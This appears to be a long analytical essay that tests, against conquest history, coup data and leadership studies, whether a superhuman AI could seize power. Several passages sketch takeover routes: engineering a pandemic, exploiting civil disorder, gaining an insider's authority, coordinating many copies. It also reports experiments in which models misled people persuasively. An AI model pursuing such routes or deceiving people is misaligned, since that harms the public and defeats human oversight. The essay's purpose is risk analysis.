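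Barnett thought Afonso had mostly taken trading ports, so his career was weak evidence about takeovers. Kokotajlo answered that Malacca, one of those ports, was a city-state whose population and army were much larger than Afonso's force. But he conceded that if disease explained the conquests of Mexico and Peru, it would no longer be far-fetched to call Afonso lucky or a genius. The clustering argument depends on having three conquests to explain, and disease might explain two of them.

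### Local armies and ordinary captains

Most of the people who conquered Mexico and Peru were not Spanish. Kokotajlo puts the native share of Cortés's army at 98%. *The Tradition of the Apotheosis in Early Spanish America* (2024) lists disease, piecemeal warfare and divisions among native peoples as causes of Spanish success, but emphasizes native allies most. In Peru, the Cañaris, Huancas and Chachapoyas fought on the Spanish side, as did supporters of the brother who had lost the Inca civil war. The Spanish forces also grew, and Lakeman writes in *Conquest of the Incas* (2025) that Cortés and Pizarro each ended up with over 1,000 Spanish soldiers.

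The conquerors' allies had plans of their own. Stefan Rinke, another of the historians in Dyck's review, sees the fall of the Aztec capital as the culmination of a larger war among Mesoamericans, in which the Tlaxcalans and others joined the Spaniards because they found them useful. Restall has come to regret the phrase "native allies", since in many cases it was the local leaders who made the alliance. A defender could still credit these alliances to the conquerors' skill. In his talk, Kokotajlo described takeover as a diplomatic process in which a challenger persuades people to obey him and uses each victory to gain allies for the next fight. But if the Tlaxcalans recruited Cortés as much as he recruited them, another captain with horses and steel might have suited them equally well.

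Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) opens with the myth that the conquest was the work of a few exceptional men. He writes, as quoted by the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, that Cortés and Pizarro "were not original in their decisions and actions". They followed routines that Spaniards had developed earlier. One was to read out a formal demand for submission, which drew on Islamic practice in Spain. Like the experience Kokotajlo describes, these routines were available to any veteran. Restall and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how much of the victory these methods explain.

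Restall also points out that much of the evidence for Cortés's genius comes from Cortés himself, which is a reason to distrust it. *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero. The Posthumous Faces of Hernando Cortés* (Restall, 2016) traces the legend to Cortés's letters to his king and to a biography that Cortés's secretary, Francisco López de Gómara, based on them. Gómara made Cortés look better by portraying Pizarro as illiterate, ignoble and greedy. Yet Pizarro started with fewer men and conquered a larger empire. Either these reputations are a poor guide to ability, or ability mattered less than the biographers thought.

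Restall estimates that about two thirds of the Spanish invaders of Mexico died in the war. He concludes that Cortés's survival was the exceptional thing about him. If Cortés had died in 1520 and another captain had finished the siege of Tenochtitlan, we would probably be reading that captain's letters instead.

Restall probably underrates Cortés, whom he considers, according to Eakin, "a mediocre captain" and incredibly lucky. In 1520 Cortés marched to the coast and defeated Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander who had come to arrest him with a larger force. Both sides had steel, horses and guns, and neither was helped by an epidemic, so none of the usual explanations for Spanish victories applies. Cortés won by bribing some of Narváez's men and attacking at night, and he then persuaded the losers to join him. This was only one contest, but it is the best evidence that he was abler than his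 peers. Rinke's judgment seems more reasonable. He grants Cortés charisma and a talent for organising, but regards him as a "typical representative" of the minor nobles seeking their fortunes in the Americas.

### The expeditions that failed

After his talk, someone asked Kokotajlo whether any attempted conquistadors had failed. He guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas without finding much and had then died of starvation or something similar. A Macmillan textbook describes four failures in what is now the United States alone, and Dyck and the chapter on first encounters mention others further south. Six of them are enough to show the range:

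| Leader | Record beforehand | Destination | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juan Ponce de León | Conquered Puerto Rico | Florida, 1521 | Died after a battle with the Calusa |
| Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón | Colonial judge | Georgia coast, 1526 | Sickness and attacks ended his settlement |
| Pánfilo de Narváez | Fought in Cuba, lost to Cortés | Gulf coast, 1528 | Shipwreck in Texas |
| Pedro de Alvarado | Served under Cortés, invaded Guatemala | Northern Inca lands, 1534 | Many died in the Andean snow, and a rival got there first |
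| Diego de Almagro | Pizarro's partner in Peru | Chile, 1535 | Found little gold and turned back |
| Hernando de Soto | Served under Pizarro in Peru | South-eastern North America, 1539 | Died in 1542 without finding an empire |

Kokotajlo's guess at the number of failed expeditions was probably too low. Alonso de Ojeda and Diego de Nicuesa both lost most of their colonists on the Caribbean mainland around 1510. Francisco de Coronado marched as far as Kansas in the early 1540s and found no gold, and Pizarro's brother Gonzalo lost most of his men in the forests east of Quito. Counting the expeditions that left Venezuela while a German banking family governed it, there were more than a dozen failures, and smaller parties presumably left fewer records.

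Most of these leaders don't seem to have been less able than the winners, judging by what they had done before they set out. De Soto had helped to conquer Peru, and he took more than 600 men to Florida, over three times as many as Pizarro had when he captured the Inca emperor. Cortés had held local office in Cuba and had never led an army when he sailed in 1519. Anyone comparing the two men in advance would surely have ranked de Soto higher. The failures of Ayllón and Narváez are the easiest to blame on a lack of ability.

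Large states with dense populations existed only in Mesoamerica and the Andes, according to the chapter *The Tradition of the Apotheosis in Early Spanish America*. A conqueror who reached one could seize a ruler whom millions obeyed, recruit subjects who resented that ruler, and take over a working system of tribute. De Soto had none of these advantages in Florida, and neither did the Spaniards in southern Chile. The Mapuche there were still fighting them in 1553 and killed the governor, Pedro de Valdivia, in an uprising that year, according to TheCollector's *5 Lesser-Known Conquistadors Who Shaped the New World*.

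Cortés did much worse elsewhere, though he was presumably no less able than he had been in 1521. He set out for Honduras in 1524 with some 3,000 Tlaxcalans, and the march killed a great many people and gained him almost nothing. His colony in Baja California failed about ten years later.

Some evidence, however, suggests that Cortés's boldness made a difference. He was the third captain to reach the region from Cuba in three years. Maya warriors inflicted heavy losses on the first expedition in 1517. Juan de Grijalva, who led the second, traded along the Mexican coast and went home. His orders did not allow him to found a settlement, but neither did those of Cortés, who ignored them. Grijalva therefore passed up a fairly similar opportunity.

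The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Cortés and Pizarro were two winners among perhaps fifteen if we count every expedition in the table and the paragraph after it. But captains who reached an unconquered empire and tried to take it won nearly every time, so Kokotajlo is right that Spaniards seldom found an empire and failed to conquer it. A captain couldn't know beforehand whether there was an empire to find, though, so an able man setting out from Cuba or Panama still faced poor odds. An AI wouldn't have this problem, since it would already know where the world's governments, factories and computers are. To that extent, the higher rate is the better comparison, provided those governments are as easy to capture as the Aztec and Inca ones were.

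### Where each explanation would place an AI

The upper-tail reply requires classing an AI with gifted individuals, and the conquests support that only if rare talent explains them. The defeat of Narváez fits that explanation, but little else in the three conquests does.

If technology was decisive, the right comparison is with small forces that had much better equipment than their opponents. An AI would gain that kind of advantage by inventing things and getting them built, or perhaps through software alone. Kokotajlo suggests that better control of drones, cyberattacks and propaganda might be enough. The size of the gap would then matter more than the quality of the strategy, just as Devereaux's legion wouldn't have needed Caesar to lead it. An AI with only a modest lead would be more like Afonso, who won by limiting himself to what his ships could do and never came close to ruling India.

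Actors with more relevant experience than their opponents are the class that best fits Kokotajlo's own account. A defender could therefore restate the premise about skill to say that the conquerors won because of abilities their enemies lacked, even if many other Spaniards had them. An AI would then only need as large an advantage over its opponents as Cortés had over his, and wouldn't have to be a greater genius than he was. Kokotajlo admits that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but thinks greater intelligence might serve the same purpose. This is uncertain, because the Inca emperor was presumably intelligent and still didn't foresee what Pizarro would do. An AI that had learned from human writing would know a great deal about people. But people will also have dealt with many weaker AI systems first, so they may be more like the Japanese who had heard about Perry than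 like the Incas.

If disease and civil war explain the conquests, an AI's chances of taking power would depend mainly on whether a collapse occurred, and it might not need to be exceptionally able. Kokotajlo thought that ordinary wars and unrest would provide enough disorder. Barnett thought the more useful lesson was that an AI might engineer a pandemic, which would require skill in biology more than in statecraft. Smallpox largely spared the Spaniards while it killed their enemies. An AI couldn't catch a disease, but it would depend on people who could until machines can maintain its power supply and computers.

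If local allies were decisive, an AI would be comparable to an outsider whom one side invites into an existing conflict. It would need to be useful to people who wanted to defeat their rivals and believed they could control it afterwards. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to ally with the Spanish in 1519, and they were treated better under Spanish rule than most of their neighbours, but they did not regain their independence.

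## What data on coups and leaders say about skill

The Spanish and Portuguese expeditions are too few to show how much ability improves the odds, and most judgments of the captains' talents come from people who already knew the outcomes. Military coups are a better source. Plotters have attempted nearly 500 of them since 1950, and political scientists list the failures alongside the successes. Researchers often also know what post the plotters held beforehand, so they can group attempts by a cause of success, such as that post, instead of by outcome.

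*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) introduced a dataset that many later researchers have built on. The paper defines a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's own elite to remove the person who governs. Napoleon's seizure of power in 1799 would fit, but those of Cortés and Lenin would not, because they attacked from outside the state. Coup data therefore leave out many of the usurpers who started with the least, whose chances were presumably worse.

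### How often coups succeed

About half of all coup attempts succeed. Powell and Thyne listed 475 attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 235 succeeded. By late 2024, their totals had reached 491 attempts and 245 successes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) also gives a total of more than 490 attempts. Powell has since added an attempt in Niger in August 2026 and announced substantial revisions, so the exact figures will change.

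A coup counts as a success here if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, which is a low bar for a comparison with usurpers like Caesar. The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which is more inclusive and covers 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed ones and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% if they are counted as attempts. Neither figure includes plots abandoned before anyone noticed them.

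Even 41% is far higher than the one in a thousand in the threshold model's main example, so a man who has carried out a coup need not be exceptionally able. The rate is high because plotters choose when to act.

In the economics working paper *When Coups Win*, Capozza (2026) models plotters who strike as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging. In this model, a success rate near one half mainly reflects the odds plotters will accept. If governments became harder to overthrow, plotters would try less often, but those who did try would win about as often as before. Capozza notes that attempts have indeed become much rarer while the success rate has barely changed.

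This makes skill harder to see in the figures. In an invented example, an ordinary plotter's chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% in four equally common situations, and a gifted plotter's is 20 points higher in each. If both act only when their chance is at least even, the ordinary plotter acts in two of the situations and wins 60% of the time, while the gifted one acts in three and wins 70%. Their success rates then differ by only 10 points, although the gifted plotter has a 20-point advantage in every situation. A defender of the upper-tail reply can fairly say that success rates understate the effect of skill.

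### Rank and belief

For his book *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed officers who had taken part in several coups in Ghana, on one side or the other. According to the historian Danny Orbach's review of the book, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), Singh found that the chance of success rises with the rank of the ringleaders. Generals do better than colonels and majors, who do better than junior officers and enlisted men.

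Singh explains this by what soldiers expect each other to do. A few soldiers usually start a coup, and the rest of the army must quickly decide whom to obey. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that people on the spot can hardly tell whether a coup will work, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Most of the officers Singh interviewed said their own politics had mattered little and that they had backed the side that seemed more likely to win. If enough soldiers believe a coup will succeed, they join it, which makes it succeed. Singh therefore thinks plotters who capture a radio station should announce that they have already won instead of explaining their grievances.

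Persuading an army that a coup's outcome is already settled sometimes takes skill. In August 1991, the Soviet officials who moved against Mikhail Gorbachev had much more force than Boris Yeltsin, who opposed them. In Singh's account, Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters lost confidence in their own soldiers and called off their attack on the parliament. But Yeltsin was also the elected president of Russia, which gave him a much larger audience than a clever captain spreading the same rumours would have had.

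Orbach accepts most of this theory but doubts it covers every case. Seven of the eight coups Singh studied in detail took place in Ghana, and the sample leaves out coups before 1950. In February 1936, for instance, Japanese junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, killed several political and military leaders, and for a few hours seemed to be winning over the undecided. Then the emperor ordered the army to put them down. Few soldiers would defy a ruler they considered divine, and the revolt ended within days. Better planning might have helped the rebels, but it could hardly have given them the emperor's authority.

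In Turkey in 2016, the plotters did roughly what Singh would have recommended by occupying a major television station and broadcasting to the nation. But they had failed to kill or capture President Erdoğan, who responded using an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

### Skill or position

Rank may partly reflect ability, since armies presumably promote some officers because they are good, but it also brings advantages that a general would lose in a country where he held no post. He commands more troops and knows more people than a captain, and others are used to obeying him. A reviewer in Australian Outlook noted that Singh's findings could reflect the extra troops as easily as a talent for managing expectations.

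*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) came closer to measuring position alone. It sorted 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 by whether the leaders already belonged to the political elite. Insiders included defence ministers, chiefs of staff, heads of the army, navy or air force, and members of ruling juntas. Everyone else was an outsider, regardless of rank. Insiders succeeded 76.4% of the time and outsiders 29%, even though plotters had to hold power for ten days instead of seven to count as successful.

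The distinction between insiders and outsiders overlaps with rank but is not the same. The plotters included a general in 49 of the outsiders' coups and did not in 40 of the insiders' coups. Gamal Abdel Nasser appears in both groups. He led the Egyptian coup of 1952 as a colonel outside the political elite, then pushed aside General Naguib in 1954 as a colonel on the ruling junta. He won both times, so outsiders can succeed, but in 1954 he belonged to a group with far better odds, though he was much the same man.

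Position also accounts for most of the modest differences between regions. Asia had the highest success rate, with 35 successes in 62 attempts, and the smallest share of attempts by outsiders. If insiders and outsiders in each region had succeeded at their worldwide rates, there would have been 34 successes in Asia, 82 in sub-Saharan Africa and 70 in the Americas. The actual numbers were 35, 83 and 71.

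Single countries can be much further from the average. In the 2024 version of Powell and Thyne's list, plotters in Venezuela had failed 13 times out of 13, while plotters in Syria and Thailand had succeeded 8 times out of 12. It is possible that Venezuela had unusually inept plotters for half a century, but it seems likelier that something about the country or its army made coups hard. (One of the losers, Hugo Chávez, led a failed coup in 1992 and won the presidency in an election six years later.)

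The gap between 76% and 29% probably overstates how much position helps. A chief of staff who fails loses a great deal, so he may wait for excellent odds, while an angry captain may act on poor ones. In August 2026, soldiers in Niger attacked an air base in the capital and moved on the presidential palace and the national broadcaster. *Niger Retakes Military Base After Failed Coup Attempt* (2026) attributes the mutiny largely to young officers frustrated by battlefield losses to Islamist militants. Government forces, reportedly with Russian help, retook the base and detained the mutineers. The president they had tried to overthrow, Abdourahmane Tchiani, had taken power in a coup three years earlier, when he commanded the presidential guard. He had held the previous president inside the palace from the first morning, whereas the mutineers had to fight their way towards it.

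### Training as a measure of skill

Foreign training is closer to what a defender means by skill, because officers receive it before they attempt a coup and keep it afterwards. In *When human capital threatens the Capitol*, Savage and Caverley (2017) examined whether American training of foreign officers leads to coups. They used data on 189 countries from 1970 to 2009 and focused on a programme that teaches subjects from infantry tactics to strategy, along with respect for civilian control.

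In the simplest comparison, from Savage and Caverley's *Training the Man on Horseback* (War on the Rocks, 2017), soldiers attempted a coup in 2.7% of cases when their country had received no foreign military training the year before, and in 5.3% when it had received some. Training still roughly doubled the odds of an attempt after Savage and Caverley adjusted for wealth, democracy, recent coups and many other factors. For the average country, that is a rise from 1% to 2% a year, according to Savage's *Europe is training military forces in weak states*.

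The doubling mostly reflects how often soldiers try. Countries with recent training accounted for 60% of the attempts and almost two thirds of the successes. If half of all attempts succeeded, the success rate was about 54% with training and 44% without it. That difference is rather small, and the figures are not adjusted for anything. But if better soldiers take on harder targets, as in the invented example above, some of the benefit of training would show up as extra attempts rather than a higher success rate.

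The training may matter for reasons other than skill. Savage and Caverley argue that it also gives officers prestige and connections. Captain Amadou Sanogo, who led a coup in Mali in 2012, had learned English in the United States and taught it on his base, where he became popular with the troops. He still wore a US Marine Corps pin, a sign that he had powerful friends abroad. The officers behind a 2008 coup in Guinea had trained in Germany and spoke German to each other so that others wouldn't understand. By contrast, Lieutenant Colonel Lamin Sanneh of the Gambia had a master's degree from the US National Defense University and wrote a six-page strategy full of Pentagon vocabulary. By then the army had purged him and he was living in exile, and his coup failed.

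The result could also arise because governments send abroad officers who were already the most ambitious, or because America trains the armies of unstable countries. Savage and Caverley answer that the United States tends to cut training after a coup, which should work against their result, and that other military aid had no similar effect. This reasonably defends the claim that training matters, but it doesn't show whether the tactics or the prestige makes the difference. Their main figures also describe countries, not individual plotters. Scharpf and Savage later set out to distinguish kinds of course in *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization* (2025), because earlier research had paid little attention to what soldiers were taught.

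### Counting Roman emperors

Most modern coup leaders replace one head of government with another and are forgotten within a generation. Roman usurpers, who had to hold an empire against other generals, are closer to the usual examples. A full count of their attempts would be useful, but the sources are poor. The *Historia Augusta*, a late Roman collection of imperial biographies, has a chapter on some thirty usurpers of the third century, several of them invented. Some real usurpers have nearly vanished from the record. In 2003 a metal detectorist in Oxfordshire dug up a coin of Domitian II, who claimed the throne in about 271. Scholars had known of only one other coin of his and had mostly dismissed it as a fake.

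Successes are easier to count in a short crisis, such as the one in Rome between June 68 and December 69, when Galba, Otho, Vitellius and Vespasian each took the throne from a predecessor. All four would count as successes under the seven-day rule. But the first three died by murder or suicide within about eight months of taking power, and only Vespasian kept it. The success rate among the four is 100% or 25%, depending on how long a usurper has to keep power to count as successful.

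Another crisis, in 193, shows that competition limits how many contenders can succeed, however skilled they are. After the imperial guard murdered one emperor and auctioned the throne to another, the governors of Upper Pannonia, Syria and Britain all made bids for power. Each directly commanded three legions. Septimius Severus, the governor of Upper Pannonia, won, partly because his province was the nearest to Italy. If all three had been military geniuses, two would still have lost. Skilled people can usually succeed only if they seldom have to compete with one another, and in a rich empire with several armies they often had to.

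### Rulers and generals

The economists Ben Jones and Ben Olken have studied whether it matters who leads a country. They first looked at leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the economy. They found 57 cases in 130 countries since 1945. In autocracies, but not in democracies, economic growth changed more around these deaths than chance would explain. In a later study, they compared successful and failed assassination attempts on national leaders, since a bullet's exact path is largely a matter of luck. Countries were more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was killed than after one survived an attempt.

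A leader's sudden death may disrupt an economy even if the successor is just as good, which could make leaders look more important than they are. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck*, used a method that doesn't rely on deaths. They first measured how much of the variation in a country's growth is associated with who was in office. This measure always overstates leaders' influence, because some happen to serve in good years. So they shuffled the order of each country's leaders at random, keeping the length of every term, and measured again. The shuffled leaders could not have caused the growth assigned to them, so the second result shows how much of the association comes from luck and long-term trends.

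The real order of leaders fitted the growth data better than all but 3 of 1,000 shuffles. Berry and Fowler estimate that differences between leaders explain about 24% of the variation in growth within countries, and that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. They found the effect in countries that had switched between autocracy and democracy and, with borderline evidence, in autocracies. They found no sign of it in countries that had always been democracies. They also found little evidence that chief executives affect their firms' performance, but clear evidence that sports coaches affect their teams' results.

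The null results do not show that anyone could do these jobs. As Berry and Fowler point out, the test detects differences between the people who get the post, so it finds nothing if careful selection has left only good candidates. This may be why the Wisconsin school superintendents looked interchangeable. The 24% is not purely a measure of skill either, because rulers also differ in their aims, and a tyrant may ruin his country on purpose. It also concerns what rulers do once in power, and someone who is very good at seizing power can be very bad at running an economy.

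Winning battles takes skills closer to those a usurper needs. In 2017 Ethan Arsht used a baseball statistic to rate thousands of generals on the battles listed on Wikipedia. For each battle, he estimated a typical general's chance of winning with the same forces, and credited the commander with the difference between that chance and the actual result. Napoleon came first, and Caesar came second with less than half of Napoleon's total.

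In Arsht's data, Napoleon won 38 of 43 battles. If each battle had been a coin toss, the chance of doing that well would be about one in eight million, so luck is not a plausible explanation even for the best record among several thousand commanders. The quality of his armies may explain some of his success, because the method adjusts for numbers better than for training and morale. The totals also favor long careers, so Alexander ranks well below Napoleon despite winning all nine of his listed battles. Even with these caveats, the record clearly shows that Napoleon was exceptionally good at winning battles.

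Napoleon was much less impressive at carrying out a coup than at commanding armies. On the second day of his seizure of power in November 1799, he gave a rambling speech to one chamber of the legislature, and deputies in the other shouted at him and jostled him until his soldiers got him out. His brother Lucien, who happened to preside over the second chamber, then went outside and persuaded the troops to clear it. So even the general with the best record in Arsht's ranking needed help from a brother who held the right office. A better test of the upper-tail reply would rate commanders only on battles they fought before trying to seize power, and then count how many of the best ones succeeded.

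### Premise 3

The third premise of the upper-tail reply is that actors as skilled as the famous usurpers usually succeed. In the coup data, the group that usually succeeds is political insiders, who win about three times in four. But already holding a post is a circumstance rather than a skill, so this rate is mainly evidence about premise 4.

The difference between insiders and outsiders substantially changes the estimated chance of a successful takeover. The earlier illustration put it at 29%, assuming that such actors win 60% of the time. It rises to 37% with the insiders' success rate and falls to 14% with the outsiders'. Neither figure is a serious forecast, because a coup replaces the leader of a state that keeps working, usually in one country, while an AI takeover would have to prevail over many governments.

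The best available measure of skill's effect is the gap of about ten points between armies with and without foreign training, and part of that gap may be due to prestige. The comparison is between human officers and other human officers who had taken fewer courses, so it can't rule out that a far greater advantage in skill would be decisive.

Defenders can draw a different argument from the coup data. Outsiders fail mostly because the rest of the army waits to see who is winning and doesn't think the outsiders are. An AI that generals and ministers already relied on for orders, intelligence and communications would be in a position more like a chief of staff's than a captain's, and it might not need to be cleverer than the officers who have won from that position.

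## Whether AI is superhuman in the abilities that win power

Premise 2 of the upper-tail reply is that a superhuman AI would be at least as skilled as the famous usurpers in the abilities that matter. People who accept it usually have intelligence in mind. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned this in May 2026 in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He had told someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

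If Patel had instead defined intelligence as skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people would not be the most intelligent. He suspects that this skill correlates with extreme power even less than height does, though he gives no data.

Either definition of intelligence creates a problem for someone defending the argument. If intelligence means getting one's way, a superintelligent AI is powerful by definition, and we learn nothing from premise 2 about any machine someone might build. If it means abstract reasoning, the usurpers' careers are poor evidence that such reasoning wins power. We can avoid the first problem by defining skill as abilities measurable before the outcome, but we would still have to decide which abilities count.

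Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy give people the wrong intuitions because their designers meant them to reward strategic reasoning and little else. He accepts that a machine could have Trump's skills and drives. But developers currently make AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and he doubts that this training does much to develop the abilities that win power.

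Patel also distinguishes individuals from groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and doesn't expect a single AI to outthink the world.

That example is less reassuring than it may seem, because an AI can be a group. A commenter on the essay imagined thousands of nearly identical copies working towards the same goals. People with different abilities have to come together before they can achieve anything large, since a brilliant physicist may be hopeless at politics and a president may have little idea what physics and technology could do with his authority behind them. One AI might combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people.

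This is a good answer to the observation that scientific and political talent seldom occur in the same person. Part of the reason may be that few people have time to spend twenty years in a laboratory and another twenty in party politics. An AI that had learned from records of both would not have to choose. But authority isn't an ability, and a thousand copies of an AI that holds no office have no more authority than one copy. The coup data also suggest that position matters, since insiders did far better than outsiders. An AI could earn trust by giving advice that kept turning out well, but the people it advised would decide how much authority to give it.

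### How far ahead a strategist can see

A different objection is that the world limits how much good strategy can achieve. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accepted for the sake of argument that AI would become far better than today's humans in many fields, but doubted that it would have a large advantage in long-range planning.

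They distinguish short-term from long-term goals by how soon someone can judge the work. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge, but nobody can assess a ten-year company strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. Processing information better helps a great deal with short-term work, but over longer periods uncertainty grows until a sophisticated forecast does no better than a simple rule of thumb. The best weather models, for example, are very useful for the next few days and nearly useless for a particular day next year.

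In a chaotic system, an enormous advantage in information can produce only a modest advantage in foresight. Suppose that small errors in a forecast double every month. Someone whose starting information is 1,000 times as accurate can then forecast only about ten months further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Another thousandfold improvement adds about ten more months. Barak and Edelman don't claim that politics is chaotic in the strict mathematical sense, so these figures are only an illustration.

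Ten extra months would still be very useful to a plotter if, as Trotsky thought, the opportunity for an uprising lasts a few months at most. A strategist also doesn't need to foresee the end of a contest if he can keep adjusting to what happens. A poker professional can't predict the cards but still wins over many hands. Someone with a 55% chance of winning each of 101 small, independent contests has about an 84% chance of winning most of them. Small advantages add up this way only if no single loss is fatal, and for someone committing treason, one could easily be.

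One reader of the essay objected that an AI would need to find only one elaborate strategy that gave it a large advantage, so the essay had to rule out every such strategy. This is right about whether a takeover is possible but has less force about whether one is likely, because even if such a strategy exists, it may be very hard to find, or may look no better in advance than many others that fail.

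Perhaps the strongest part of the argument is about who the AI's opponents would be. Barak and Edelman compare a long-term AI with humans helped by short-term AI systems. They imagine a firm run entirely by AI competing with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers. If the human-led firm gets most of the benefit of AI, the other firm's advantage may be small. This assumes that the AI helpers are on the humans' side. If the human executive's AI advisers were copies of the system he was competing against, he might be worse off than without them.

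### Clever people and leaders

Barak and Edelman support their argument with figures on Swedish men, taken from a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues. The scores come from tests that the men took for military service:

| Occupation | Average cognitive score (standard deviations above the mean) | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
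| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

The heads of large firms earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on average on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores.

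This doesn't follow. Leaders can have a low average score even if a high score helps a lot, because very few people score very high. Suppose that one man in a thousand comes to run a large firm, and that the threshold model describes who does. These chief executives average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean if the test score accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the contest. A man three standard deviations above the mean is then about eight times as likely as men in general to reach the top (0.8% instead of 0.1%). But only about 1.3% of the chief executives score that high, because so few men do.

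The same calculation also partly supports Barak and Edelman, since more than 99% of those very clever men never run a large firm. If ability kept helping at the same rate, an actor six standard deviations above the mean would succeed only about 5% of the time, far less often than when skill explained more of the variance.

The test also measures only one kind of ability. Dal Bó and colleagues found that Swedish politicians also scored above average on an assessment of leadership potential, and an AI might be superhuman at leadership too. Scores within a profession also depend on who wants to join it. A clever student may prefer medicine to management for reasons unrelated to how well he would manage. Barak and Edelman answer a related objection by arguing that companies pay their chief executives so much that they would surely hire cleverer ones if it helped. That is plausible, although a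 board may find it hard to tell which candidate's cleverness would help.

### What extra intelligence adds

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, has wider doubts about how much intelligence adds to a person's power. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from knowledge other people accumulated and from ways of cooperating that Alice didn't have. Living geniuses have roughly the same comforts as Bob, which suggests that individual intelligence adds little even when everyone shares the same knowledge.

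Grace infers that we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat cleverer than any person to match what a whole society can do. About a hundred thousand people worked for several years on the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs, even though they included John von Neumann, whom his colleagues thought almost inhumanly clever. An AI that made one part of such a project much faster might still have to wait for the rest.

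She concedes that this may not protect people much, since an AI can read most of what humans have written and would probably coordinate with other AI systems better than people do. She is more confident that an AI's position in society would matter, because people could refuse to pay it, to let it own property or to put it in charge of anything.

Grace also asks how much room for improvement, or "headroom", exists above human level. Nobody can win more often at noughts and crosses than a careful human does. Persuasion might have a similar limit if listeners soon learned to distrust whatever worked. In a competition, though, an actor only needs to be better than the opponent. Grace gives the example of a brilliant AI prosecutor facing an equally brilliant AI defence lawyer, so that trials end much as before. If one side got the better lawyer first, it would have an advantage.

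A footnote in her essay draws what may be the most useful distinction here, between fields where an AI only has to be better than the best individual and fields where it has to match an organisation. In mathematics, the first AI to solve a problem that no human can solve has only slightly surpassed the best mathematician, but it has also surpassed all of humanity. To surpass humanity at building weapons, it has to match an organisation. Parts of a takeover could be of either kind. Finding an unknown flaw in a military network seems to depend on the best single discoverer, while occupying a capital takes many people or robots.

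Grace argues that intelligence isn't an overwhelming advantage, citing estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. This is a weak test, because most people with high IQs aren't trying to get as much money or power as they can. She also rejects the reply that humans are too similar to show what intelligence can do. The best and worst chess players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, and AI took about forty years to get from amateur play to beating the world champion in 1997. AI has since become far better than the champions, so in chess, at least, there was plenty of room to improve on the best humans.

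### Persuading people and predicting events

By late 2026, AI had reached expert level in much computer work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He notes that this definition excludes dealing with other people, which is most of what a usurper does.

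The best evidence on AI's social abilities concerns persuasion. In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people taking an online quiz chatted with a persuader who tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The persuader was either a human who earned a bonus for succeeding or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Quiz takers gave the answer the persuader wanted about 68% of the time with Claude and 60% with the humans. Claude did better than the humans both when it told the truth and when it misled people.

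Those humans had a reason to try hard but weren't experts. Francesco Salvi and colleagues, also in 2025, had 900 Americans debate social and political questions with either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent would move towards its side were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, GPT-4 had no clear advantage. In the study that Clark's newsletter reported in 2026, AI systems outdid human experts in text conversations.

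These results count against Barak and Edelman's scepticism about manipulation. They pointed out that being cleverer doesn't help much in getting a bone from a dog or a toy from a child. But adults will at least listen to a long argument. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the models were most persuasive when they packed their messages with factual claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

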